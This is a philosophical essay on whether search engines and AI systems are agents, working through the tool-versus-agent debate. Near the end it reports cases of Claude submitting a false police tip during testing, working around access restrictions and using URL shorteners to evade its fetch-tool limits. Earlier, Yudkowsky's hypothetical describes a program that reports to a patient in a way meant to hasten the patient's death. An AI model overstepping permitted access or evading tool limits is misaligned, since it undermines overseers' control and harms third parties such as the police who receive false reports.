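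Some rival definitions from the 1990s are stricter. The computer scientist Pattie Maes required an agent to *try* to fulfil goals, which again raises the question of whether a search engine tries to do anything. The robotics researcher Tim Smithers required an agent to start and keep up an interaction with its environment, which fits the crawler better than the ranker. Later researchers have looked for tests that don't depend on words like "try".

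### Matchboxes and levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders, who count some software as a moral agent, set three conditions that any agent must meet. It must be *interactive* (it changes state in response to a stimulus), *autonomous* (it can also change state without one) and *adaptive* (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Whether a system meets them depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer takes into account.

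Floridi's later chapter *Artificial agents and their moral nature* illustrates this with Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it might face, with coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. After the game, the operator adjusts the beads that stood for Menace's moves, removing them if it lost, doubling them if it drew and quadrupling them if it won. With these adjustments, Menace eventually stops losing.

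An observer can't see Menace adapt in a single game but can see its play improve over a whole tournament, and at that level it meets all three conditions for agency. But if the observer can also look inside the boxes, the apparent change of rule is only a change in the number of beads, which follows fixed instructions. At this level Menace is not adaptive, so it isn't an agent.

A search engine with a click-trained ranker gets similar results:

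| Condition | Observer sees a month of queries, lists and taps | Observer also sees the code and the stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive | yes | yes |
| Autonomous | yes, since lists change between searches | yes, since the crawler works to its own schedule |
| Adaptive | yes, since the order seems to follow people's taps | no, since a fixed procedure updates the weights |
| Agent | yes | no |

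A fixed ranker doesn't change its own formula. But an observer at the first level can't see the engineers, so when they revise the formula, the engine seems to have adapted by itself.

It is odd that a company could turn its program into an agent by hiding the code. Floridi accepts something close to this, because most users of modern software can't read its code, and the appropriate level of description for them leaves it out. He denies that this makes every description equally good, since we can compare levels by how informative they are or how much they explain. But the level that includes the code usually explains more, and at that level the search engine doesn't qualify as an agent.

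The second column of the table is also too strict. If we could observe every connection in a person's brain, learning to ride a bicycle might look like a change of state under fixed laws. People would then fail the test for the same reason as Menace. So being able to describe a ranker's learning as the updating of stored numbers is a poor reason to deny that it adapts.

Other critics object to the conditions themselves. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same method to show how computers differ from human moral agents, by comparing a user's view of a program with its designer's. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca concentrates on these three conditions and argues that existing AI systems are not agents in a way comparable to organisms. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier recommends a narrower concept of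 agent for AI research: something that things can be "up to". This is close to Richard Taylor's reason for denying that acid acts, and it's at least as hard to test.

### Betting on a device or an agent

In Dennett's view, we should treat something as having goals when doing so predicts its behaviour well. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation that compares two kinds of hypothesis about a system. A *device* hypothesis is a rule that gives the probability of each output directly from the earlier inputs and outputs. An *agent* hypothesis names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take one of the best actions for reaching it, with some probability ε of doing something else.

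There are many possible devices and many possible goals, so Orseau and colleagues average over each kind. Let *M*(device) be the probability that the device hypotheses together gave to what the system actually did, with each hypothesis weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. *M*(agent) is the same for the agent hypotheses. If the two kinds start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*(agent) / (*M*(agent) + *M*(device))

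In the most general version, a hypothesis that takes *n* bits to write down has a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves its weight and simpler explanations are favoured. Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without looking ahead is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers when described as a device, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well.

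Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. The devices reacted only to the triangle's last move and to what was directly in front of it. The likelihoods they report give these odds:

| What the triangle did | Favoured description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
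| Went straight to a balloon | agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | agent | nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | device | 12 to 1 |

A roundabout route to the balloon is stronger evidence of an agent than a direct one. The balloon was difficult to reach, and a longer route also provides more evidence.

In another trial the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When the agent hypotheses allowed for changes of goal, the calculation favoured them by about 700 trillion to 1. Without that allowance, it would have favoured the device hypotheses by about a trillion to 1. The triangle's path was the same both times, so the result can depend enormously on which hypotheses the observer thought to include. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call the probability subjective because it reflects the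 observer's biases and background knowledge.

The same is true of a search engine. An engineer who knows the ranking formula already has a good device hypothesis. The woman doesn't know the formula, and "it wants to show me useful pages" may be the best short description she can find. Google's ranker uses more than 100 signals and hand-set thresholds, so it might count as an agent for the same reason as AlphaGo. But a complicated formula doesn't seem like a good reason to credit something with goals.

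### Three lists after a bridge closes

Suppose the pharmacy nearest to the woman is across a river, and the bridge closes for repairs. People who saw this pharmacy listed first used to be able to walk there and buy medicine, but now they reach a barrier. The engine's output hasn't changed, but following it no longer gets them to the pharmacy.

Let the odds between device and agent be even at first, and suppose that the device hypothesis gives a probability of 0.9 to the old response, with the same pharmacy at the top. The agent hypothesis gives it only 0.1, because an engine that was trying to help people get medicine would probably put another pharmacy first. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) Each old response then multiplies the odds in favour of a device by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9:

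- after one old response, 9 to 1
- after two, 81 to 1
- after three, 729 to 1, or a probability of about 99.9%.

If the engine had changed the list all three times, the odds would be 729 to 1 for an agent.

This calculation relies on two assumptions. The first is that the engine could have found out about the bridge. If it could not, an agent would give the old response too, just as a helpful librarian would recommend the pharmacy if nobody had told her about the repairs. Both hypotheses would then predict the same list, so the odds would stay even.

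The second is that the three lists are separate pieces of evidence. If a program always gives the same answer to the same query, asking it three times tells us no more than asking once, and the odds should stay at 9 to 1. Queries from three different streets near the river would be better evidence.

The bridge case also goes beyond the maze experiment because it changes the consequences of what the system does. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, criticise Orseau and colleagues for considering only how a system actually behaves. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe and stop the water, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would not adapt. Kenton and colleagues also point out that when a system has only a couple of possible outputs, a description in terms of goals can hardly be shorter than a list of what it does.

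### The mouse, the ice and the cheese

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adopt a different policy, or rule for choosing what to do, if their actions affected the world differently. In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10%.

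The mouse has a 70% chance of getting the cheese if it goes right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and a 30% chance if it goes left. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, these figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the move will start going left. The mouse would also switch if the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way.

The causal diagram has two layers. The first represents what happens in a single round:

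choice → position → cheese

The second layer has one *mechanism* for each of these: the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first would change the second. The place of the cheese and the slipperiness of the ice each have an arrow to the mouse's rule, since the mouse responds to both.

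To find the arrows, an experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, keeps the others fixed, and checks what responds. Each change has to last for many rounds so that the mouse can learn about it. Two further checks separate a goal from a means, and a decision from a mere reaction:

1. The experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. The mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means.
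2. The experimenter makes the mouse's choice irrelevant to its position. Now the mouse has no reason to change its rule when the cheese moves. If it changed its rule anyway, it would not be doing so for the sake of the result.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right decisions and goals under certain assumptions. One assumption is that every agent always makes the best choice available to it, which real mice and people often don't. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts their definition under the name "functional agency" and notes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people apply to human beings.

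### The test on two rankers and a team of engineers

A *fixed ranker* fails because it still puts the nearest pharmacy first after the bridge closes, however many people turn back at the river. Its list may have been ideal the day before, but only in the way the rock was ideal for the pipe.

A *click-trained ranker* does better. People who know about the bridge stop tapping the nearest pharmacy, so the ranker gives distance less weight and another pharmacy moves to the top. Its policy has changed because its old list no longer leads to taps, so the ranker fits the short definition of an agent.

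The ranker may still fail the second check. If everyone's phone shuffled the results before displaying them, the ranker's order would have no effect on what people tap. But if the ranker uses taps to estimate how useful each page is, it would keep lowering the weight for distance, because people would still avoid the pharmacy across the river. The mouse wouldn't keep adjusting a choice that made no difference. This ranker responds to what people prefer, but not because its order influences what they do.

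A different program might try whole orderings of the results and keep the ones that earned more clicks. With the results shuffled, no ordering would do better than another, so the program would have nothing to respond to. The program would pass both checks. Both programs learn from clicks, but this test distinguishes them by what they learn.

Kenton and colleagues treat a similar system, a content recommender that aims to get clicks, as an agent. Critics worry that such systems push users towards extreme opinions, which make their clicks easier to predict. Other researchers had proposed training the recommender on clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change anyone's mind. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the model came from. If engineers built it from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations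 changes the model, which in turn changes the recommender's policy. The recommender could therefore still be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

The *fixed ranker together with its engineers* passes the test. The engineers hear complaints about the bridge and reduce the weight for distance. If phones shuffled every list, the engineers would have little reason to change the weight. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that a thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. If somebody rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, but designers who knew about the change would have built the thermostat differently.

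They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. That may be right for a program produced by automatic training, because that process is itself a machine. It's less informative when the process consists of people. An umbrella also passes the test if its makers are included, because they would have designed it differently if rain came up from the ground. The engineers would pass without the ranker, so by including them we learn about the firm and hardly anything about the engine.

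The test also differs from Butlin's in two ways. Butlin requires a system to learn to do one thing for the sake of a later one, but under this test the mouse counts as an agent even though it makes only a single choice. Butlin would also still call a program an agent after engineers stopped its learning, whereas Kenton and colleagues generally would not, because its policy could no longer change. Their view fits our reaction to the bridge better, since a program that can't respond to the closure seems to have stopped aiming at anything. But an experienced driver who can no longer form new memories can't learn a new policy either, and still drives on purpose.

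Another difficulty is that when a robot helps a person and both have exactly the same goal, the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error to be corrected in later work. If the woman and a learning engine both aimed to get her to an open pharmacy, the procedure might also treat them as one agent. That result would be poor evidence for Tomczyk's view that a person and a machine can form a single agent.

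### Does the answer depend on the frame?

Kenton and colleagues admit that their results depend on which variables the diagram includes. If the diagram leaves out a real decision but includes something that the decision affects, the procedure labels the effect as a decision. Suppose somebody leaves the engineers out of a diagram of the pharmacy engine and then watches the engine for a year. The order of results will change after the bridge closes, and the fixed ranker will seem to have decided to change it.

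Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, generalise this. They argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a *reference frame*, by which they mean a set of choices about how to apply the concept. They start from the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, which they divide into four, and argue that each requires such a choice:

- **Boundary.** A person using a stick to feel their way may or may not count the stick as part of themselves. Similarly, we can draw the boundary of a learning program around all of its network or only the last few layers.
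- **Source of action.** Whether a system originates what it does depends on the variables in the causal model, as in the diagram without engineers.
- **Goal.** We can describe anything as pursuing a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, we need a further principle, such as whether the description is useful.
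- **Adaptation.** If any change of output counts as adapting, a fixed ranker adapts whenever it gets a different query. If only a change of rule counts, it never does.

The last two points are convincing. People who disagree about whether a fixed ranker adapts often agree about everything it does. The argument about boundaries is weaker, because it changes the original condition. Barandiaran and colleagues required an agent to mark *itself* off, as a cell does by producing its membrane. Choosing to study half a cell doesn't change where its membrane is.

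It is also unclear how much follows from frame-dependence. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track. Both descriptions are true, and physics has exact rules for converting one into the other. Abel and colleagues have no such rules yet. They present their claim as philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames to later work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary but hope to find defensible principles for choosing one. If they find any, some frames will be better than others, and the choice won't be entirely arbitrary.

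For the pharmacy engine, we can at least say which choice of frame gives which answer. The fixed ranker adapts to the query but not to the consequences of its list, and this is true in any frame that distinguishes the two kinds of adaptation. Whether it *really* adapts is then a question about which sense of the word matters for agency.

### Rules that change themselves

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of somebody's perspective instead of the system. They propose a condition that researchers could measure. They divide systems into three classes by how they turn an input *I* into a response *R*, ignoring random noise:

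- **Class I**: *R* = α*I*. The system passes the input on, perhaps amplified by a factor α that doesn't depend on it. It has no memory.
- **Class II**: *R* = *T*[*I*]. The system transforms the input in a way that we can't simply reverse. It may remember earlier inputs, but the rule *T* stays the same.
- **Class III**: *R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] and *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ). The rule itself changes from one moment *t* to the next, depending on the system's own earlier responses.

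Kagan and colleagues claim that only Class III systems can be agents, but they don't claim that all Class III systems are. They simulated one system of each class and fed it regularly varying signals. The first was a thermostatic switch, which responded at once and always in the same proportion. The second was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. Its response lagged behind the input by a constant amount. The third was a memristor that also adjusted its own sensitivity, and its lag and sensitivity drifted over time. An experimenter could look for such drift without knowing what the system was made of.

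A fixed ranker seems to belong in Class II. We can't recover the query from the list, and the index keeps information from earlier crawls, but the rule stays the same. The condition would therefore exclude it as an agent. A click-trained ranker belongs in Class III, because its earlier lists affect the clicks that change its rule, so the condition leaves open whether it is an agent. Meeting the condition doesn't show much, since the third simulated device meets it without learning anything or having any goal beyond the target values its designers set.

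The classes are also less objective than they look. In the Class III equations, *G* never changes. If we count the current rule *T* as part of the system's stored state, the two equations become one fixed rule for updating a larger state, which puts the system in Class II. The same problem arose with Menace, where the beads played the role of *T*. Kagan and colleagues could reply that the rule changes slowly and the ordinary state quickly, and that their measurements detect the slow drift. That distinction is reasonable, but it still depends on a choice about what to count as a rule. Their examples are not entirely consistent either. They list the classical on/off thermostat in Class I but the "bang-bang" thermostat, which also switches between on and off, in Class II.

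### When behaviour misleads

Kagan and colleagues object more generally to judging agency by behaviour, because very different processes can produce the same behaviour. They also point out that a poor result can hide a real ability. For example, the best poker player at the table may lose through bad luck, even though the same decisions would have won with other cards.

The poker example is a good reason to watch more than one hand, but behaviour is still worth testing, because with enough different cards the better player's skill will show. Kenton and colleagues' method deliberately changes a system's circumstances to see what it does. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) takes the idea further, with an algorithm that uses a system's choices under many interventions to work out how the variables in its environment affect each other. If a system makes good choices under enough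 different conditions, its behaviour can reveal a good deal about what it has learned.

But a designer can anticipate a test. Google's engineers could connect a fixed ranker to a feed of road closures and add a rule that lowers the score of any pharmacy behind a closed bridge. The ranker would then pass the bridge test without having learned anything. If a tester tried something the engineers hadn't thought of, such as a strike by pharmacists, they could add a rule for that too. The more unexpected changes a system copes with, the less likely it is that somebody prepared for each of them. But no finite series of tests can rule this out, and tests can't distinguish a trained program from one that copies it exactly, as in Butlin's case.

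Tests can also mistake an agent for a device. Suppose a clerk's manager has ordered her to recommend the nearest pharmacy whatever happens. She goes on recommending it after the bridge closes, and three such answers would give odds of 729 to 1 that she is a device. She is plainly an agent, but her goal is to keep her job, which the closure doesn't affect. If an experimenter threatened to dismiss her for bad advice, her answer would change. A system that ignores one kind of consequence may respond to another, so a negative result is evidence only that the system lacks the goal the experimenter had in mind.

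Kenton and colleagues intend their definition of an agent to work from a system's architecture as well as from experiments, so Google's engineers can apply it to a search engine by reading the code. A woman searching for a pharmacy sees only the results. If the pharmacy across the river drops down her list a week after the bridge closes, she can't tell whether a ranker learned from other people's taps or an engineer changed a number by hand.

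## What would turn a search engine into an agent?

The pharmacy engine finishes by displaying a list, whether its ranker learns from taps or engineers adjust it by hand. Holden Karnofsky thought this last step made such a program a tool. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), he and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to create Skype, debated by telephone and then by email how dangerous very capable AI would be. Tallinn was the more worried of the two.

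### Report or execute

Karnofsky's model of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver is free to ignore it. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reproduces part of his 2012 essay, lists Google Search among the programs that work in essentially the same way.

In the emails, Karnofsky wrote out a far more capable version of Google Maps as a few lines of code. In words, the program would:

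1. work out from the user's request what would count as a good result
2. take each possible action and predict its outcome from a fixed set of data
3. score the outcomes and keep the action with the best score
4. report that action to the user.

The fourth step is a single line, `report($leading_action)`. If a programmer replaces "report" with "execute", the program carries out the action, though the first three steps are unchanged. As the 2012 essay defines them, tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but a tool then summarises the calculation, while an agent performs the action.

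Karnofsky found this reassuring, because programmers who can separate the last step can also leave it out. He called it a category error to say that a tool wants something, since none of its steps is an instruction to increase the quantity. That seems right as far as it goes, because a crime novelist can work out the best way to rob a bank without trying to rob one.

Tallinn drew the opposite lesson. Somebody could attach a trivial "master" program that asks the tool what to do, does it, and asks again. In Tallinn's example, the program keeps asking which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such an extension would probably be easy, but replied that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless someone connects the two, "something that is neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

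Changing one line would make less difference to the pharmacy engine. Google Maps ranks routes, which are actions a driver can take, whereas the engine ranks pages. "Executing" the top page could only mean opening it. Google's "I'm Feeling Lucky" button has long done this by taking the user straight to the first result, but hardly anyone would say that it turns the engine into an agent. Executing the top result matters only if the engine has compared actions by their likely outcomes. An engine that compared the likely outcomes of ordering from the first pharmacy and sending the woman to the second would be one line away from acting on its answer.

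The requirement that a tool work from a fixed set of data raises a further difficulty. Some critics had told Karnofsky that a tool would need to collect data, which is already something an agent does. He answered that a tool takes its data as given, perhaps with a few safe, predetermined ways of getting more. Google's crawler fits that exception, since fetching pages is simple and routine. But it fetches them without first getting anyone's approval, so one of Karnofsky's own examples of a tool contains a part that executes actions.

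### Is reporting harmless?

Karnofsky's essay criticized the Singularity Institute, a research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded. Yudkowsky's 2012 response, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, treats reporting as a difficult step in its own right. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. A more advanced program might recommend a DNA sequence that cures cancer, and nobody would be able to check its reasons.

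Designers would then want explanations that people can understand. To provide them, the program would have to model its user, predict how each possible explanation would change the user's beliefs, and pick the one with the best effect. It would then be choosing among actions after all, in order to influence a person.

Yudkowsky borrows a reader's example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program predicts that the patient will despair and die sooner if told that death is certain and close, so it reports that. The patient's death gets rid of the disease, and the treatment costs nothing. Yudkowsky argues that an instruction such as "just make suggestions" has to be translated into mathematics, and the mathematics may permit things that the English seemed to exclude.

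This is a good objection to a program that selects its output by predicting the reader's reaction. It doesn't apply to a fixed ranker, which scores pages without any model of the woman. But a list can influence people, as Epstein and Robertson's experiments with voters showed. If a program chose the order of results because of how it would influence people, the program would be acting on them even though it only displayed a list. So whether a program chooses its output for its effects seems more important than whether it displays or executes.

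Yudkowsky also disputes Karnofsky's impression that nearly all software gives advice. Computers reallocate memory without asking the user, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs buy and sell shares within microseconds. People notice the programs that make suggestions because they deal with those directly. The examples refute the generalisation, but they also show that even simple systems can act on their own calculations. A fuel controller does this, and it is hardly more of an agent than a thermostat.

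### Why people turn tools into agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016, that tools of Karnofsky's kind are unlikely to remain tools. One reason is that agents are more useful. People want to reach their destination, and good directions are only a substitute, as the list was for the woman who wanted medicine.

Gwern supports this with Amdahl's law, which describes how little a whole process can gain from speeding up one part of it. If a person accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the speed. Suppose the pharmacy engine needs one second to produce its list and the woman needs 19 seconds to read it and choose. Making the engine instantaneous would save her a twentieth of the time, and any larger saving would have to come from the reading and choosing.

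People can also become the weakest part of the process. When chess players first teamed up with computers, the players chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later they mostly chose among moves the computer suggested. According to Gwern, from about 2007 teams increasingly lost because of the human partner's mistakes, including slips of the mouse.

The other reason is that agents learn better. A program that can choose which data to examine, how long to calculate and what to try next can learn more efficiently than one that has to take whatever data it gets. Gwern adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by only reporting, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. He acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when it's better not to act.

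In the argument about learning, "action" is a very broad term that includes deciding which part of an image to process and which training example to study next. A crawler that visits fast-changing pages more often also acts in this sense. So the argument gives us reason to expect that good tools will contain programs that make choices, but not that they will book or buy anything. The reason to expect shopping programs comes from the argument from usefulness.

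Gwern describes a case close to a search engine, in which YouTube replaced a program that predicted the next video with one trained by REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method. Both programs only display suggestions, so nothing important changed by Karnofsky's outline. But the change could matter a great deal by Butlin's test, because reinforcement learning can teach a program to choose a suggestion for its effect on what the viewer does later.

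Gwern also describes drivers as "appendages" of Google Maps. When thousands of them follow its directions, they change the traffic, sometimes for the worse. Like the man who obeys the thermostat on a web page, they carry out instructions that the program only displays. This makes the display quite powerful, though each driver can still leave the route.

### What happened after 2011

Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI. The first versions of ChatGPT partly matched this expectation. Chai and Railton describe them as able to answer questions, summarise documents and write poems, but only in reaction to a prompt. A general-purpose program was therefore possible without anything like a standing goal.

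Developers then built programs that let such models search for information, use other software and continue for many steps. This arrangement is close to Tallinn's master program. Chai and Railton, in the July 2026 version of their paper, count agents that use websites, operate computers or write code among the most commercially mature kinds. Robots are mostly still in research or early use. AI systems also pilot vehicles now, so people have already connected route planners to cars.

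Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, observes that most of these agents can revise their plans, check their progress and continue until they judge a task complete, but that a request, a schedule or some other event usually has to start them. The main ability they lack is deciding whether anything needs doing at all, which Ferreira calls the activation problem. In his example, an assistant receives a warning from work, messages about a school event and a health alert within minutes, and has to decide which of them, if any, justifies an interruption.

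For Ferreira, a system that acts only when told to is still an agent if it meets certain minimum conditions. An agent is "delegated" rather than autonomous if it works for somebody who can withdraw its authority. A program that buys medicine at the woman's request would be a candidate for delegated agency, even though it depends on her request.

### Seven capacities

Chai and Railton don't draw a single line between tools and agents. They list seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent:

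1. **Representation**: detecting and representing the surroundings, the system's own state and the things it could do.
2. **Goal-directedness**: having or acquiring goals, or a measure of value, and using its resources to pursue them.
3. **Expectation**: estimating how valuable each available behaviour would be.
4. **Decision-making**: selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of those estimates or other criteria.
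5. **Planning and self-monitoring**: working out and carrying through a series of steps over time.
6. **Learning**: noticing when results differ from expectations and revising the expectations.
7. **Autonomy**: doing all this more or less without outside control.

The capacities build on one another. For example, expectation combines representation with goals, and autonomy is the ability to use the other six independently. A smoke alarm works without supervision, but it has little autonomy in this sense because it has so few of the other capacities.

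Chai and Railton describe each agent by its profile across the list. A sponge larva has a low profile. It can't plan and has only a precursor of a nervous system, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. They see little reason to deny that it is an agent of a limited kind. Their example at the higher end is a program that buys a cinema ticket at someone's request. It checks what is showing, reads reviews, takes into account the person's past preferences for films and times, and pays.

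Applying the list to four kinds of search system gives roughly these profiles. The entries are judgements about typical systems, and a particular product may differ.

| Capacity | Fixed ranker | Click-trained ranker | Engine that writes answers | System that searches and buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | the query and the pages | also people's taps | the query and what the pages say | also the state of the order and the steps open to it |
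| Goal-directedness | hardly any | weak: updates improve some measure | weak: produces a relevant answer | strong, though the user sets the goal |
| Expectation | no, it scores pages and not outcomes | some, if it predicts taps | little | yes, it compares the likely results of different steps |
| Decision-making | orders the pages | orders the pages | selects and words the claims | chooses a shop and places the order |
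| Planning and self-monitoring | no | no | some, if it checks its draft and searches again | yes |
| Learning | no | yes, from many users over time | mostly before release | often within a task, sometimes between tasks |
| Autonomy | from query to list | from query to list, and when updating its rule | from query to answer | from request to purchase |

The two rankers differ mainly in learning, and neither plans. A click-trained ranker may be better at learning than a shopping program, since it adjusts to thousands of people's clicks, while some shopping programs start every task afresh. So the systems don't simply gain abilities from one column to the next.

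The largest difference is between the last column and the rest. When the woman asked the program for medicine and the first pharmacy turned out not to deliver, the program kept the goal and tried another, whereas a ranker has already finished by the time anyone discovers such a problem. To switch pharmacies, the program has to represent the failure, compare the remaining options and start the next step. The bridge closure, which tested whether an engine would change its policy, required something similar, but over days or weeks and without a plan.

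An engine that writes answers is harder to classify. Chai and Railton say that we can hardly speak of intelligent agency where a system's domain is limited to seeking and processing information, yet they also write that inquiry is a form of agency. The second claim seems closer to the truth, since a detective who only collects information is plainly acting. If an engine found that two pages gave different opening hours and searched for a third to settle the matter, it would be doing a little of what a detective does. An engine that only reworded the top three pages would be much closer to a ranker.

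A system also doesn't need to be able to buy anything to count as an agent. Chai and Railton count the program in a pair of smart glasses as one. It guides the wearer through a task by observing the work, giving an instruction, monitoring what the wearer does and adapting the next instruction. It acts on the world only through the wearer's hands, so it would presumably be a tool under Karnofsky's outline.

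Chai and Railton's verdict is more convincing. A pharmacy engine might detect from the woman's phone that she had stopped outside a locked door, send her to the second pharmacy and update the first one's hours. Although everything it did for her would still appear on a screen, it would be much more like an agent than the "I'm Feeling Lucky" button, which executes its choice and then stops.

Ferreira warns against treating any such list as sufficient. A system may have memory, tools, goals and a planner and still fail to behave as an agent, if the planner doesn't understand why a step matters or the memory doesn't supply facts when the system needs them. Ferreira thinks agency depends on how the parts are organised. Chai and Railton would largely agree, because they also say that the capacities have to work together. This makes the table less decisive, since a system could get a "yes" in every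 row and still be badly organised.

### A typology that sorts by standing

Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, asks what type of agency a system might have rather than how much. The typology classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. Fourie calls three conventional, three contested and two controversial.

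An adult human is conventionally both a moral and a legal agent, and a company is conventionally a collective, non-human legal agent. If an AI system were an agent, it would be an individual non-human one, which is controversial for both legal and moral agency. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI technology meets the conditions for moral agency. Legal agency is the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions, and it is narrower than legal personhood. A newborn baby, for example, has rights but can't sign a contract.

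Chai and Railton's list ranks the shopping program far above the fixed ranker. The typology ranks them equally because the law doesn't currently let either take on duties by its own act, however well the shopping program plans. Under the typology, the firm that runs the engine clearly counts as a legal agent, regardless of how it represents the world or learns from its mistakes.

A cat stalking a bird has no obvious place in the typology, because it is neither making a contract nor doing right or wrong. Fourie does consider animals, but as possible holders of legal standing, and discusses Anscombe's and Davidson's accounts of intention as part of moral agency. The typology is much more useful for deciding who could answer for an action than for deciding whether something acts.

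Fourie cautiously suggests that legal agency for very capable systems might help where nobody can trace a system's persistent behaviour to a particular human decision, but it should add to the responsibility of developers and owners rather than replace it. Chai and Railton similarly compare such systems to companies, which the law regulates and fines without supposing that they have a unified mind. Neither proposal would help much with the pharmacy engine, because a court can already attribute its mistakes to the firm.

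### A link to a form, and a false tip

In a case involving the police in July 2026, an AI model went beyond what a search engine does. If someone searches for how to report information about a murder in Philadelphia, a search engine can list the police department's website for submitting tips on unsolved cases. The person then decides whether to open the page, what to write and whether to send it. The "I'm Feeling Lucky" button can open the first result directly, but it doesn't fill in the form.

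Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and perform them. On a page of that police website, Claude filled in and submitted a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this from Anthropic in October. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them.

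Four of Chai and Railton's capacities account for most of the difference:

- *Representation*: a ranker treats the page as something to put in order, while Claude treated it as a set of boxes to fill in and a button to press.
- *Planning*: Claude had to choose a task, fill in the form and submit it.
- *Decision-making*: Claude started the steps it had chosen.
- *Autonomy*: Claude submitted the form without a person deciding to send that particular tip.

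Learning played no obvious part. The goal came partly from Anthropic, which set the general assignment, and partly from Claude, which supplied the particular task. This is somewhat unusual because, according to Chai and Railton, people still specify most of the goals of such systems, which are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans.

A crude script could have put a false tip in the same records by typing random words into every form it found. So neither the false tip nor access to the "submit" button shows that Claude was an agent. Changing the circumstances would give better evidence. For example, we could tell Claude that detectives read every submission and see whether it stops.

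Other cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) come closer to that kind of evidence. Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get past limits in its page-fetching tool. Anthropic calls most of the reported behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The company says the cases had minimal impact on the world.

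Persistence distinguishes Claude from a search engine more clearly than the false tip does. If a page won't load, the crawler records an error and perhaps tries again later, on a schedule set by its engineers. Claude kept its aim but changed its method. In 1890 William James, one of the founders of psychology, treated this as the mark of a mind. He wrote that iron filings blocked by a card keep pressing towards the magnet behind it, while Romeo soon finds a way round the wall to Juliet. The crawler is more like the filings, though its retries make it slightly more flexible.

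### The engine inside the agent

Suppose the woman's shopping program uses the ordinary pharmacy engine. The program is a much better candidate for agency than the engine, but being used by the program doesn't make the engine an agent, since the engine does the same work no matter who or what sends the query.

One way to identify the instrument is to consider what would happen if each part were replaced or removed. If the program switched to a different search engine halfway through, it could keep its goal, its plan and its record of which pharmacies had refused to deliver. Without the language model that chooses the steps, however, the search engine could not continue the order. The engine can still greatly affect the outcome, since a bad list of results may send the order to the wrong shop, but it remains an instrument, just as a map does when its errors send a driver to the wrong place.

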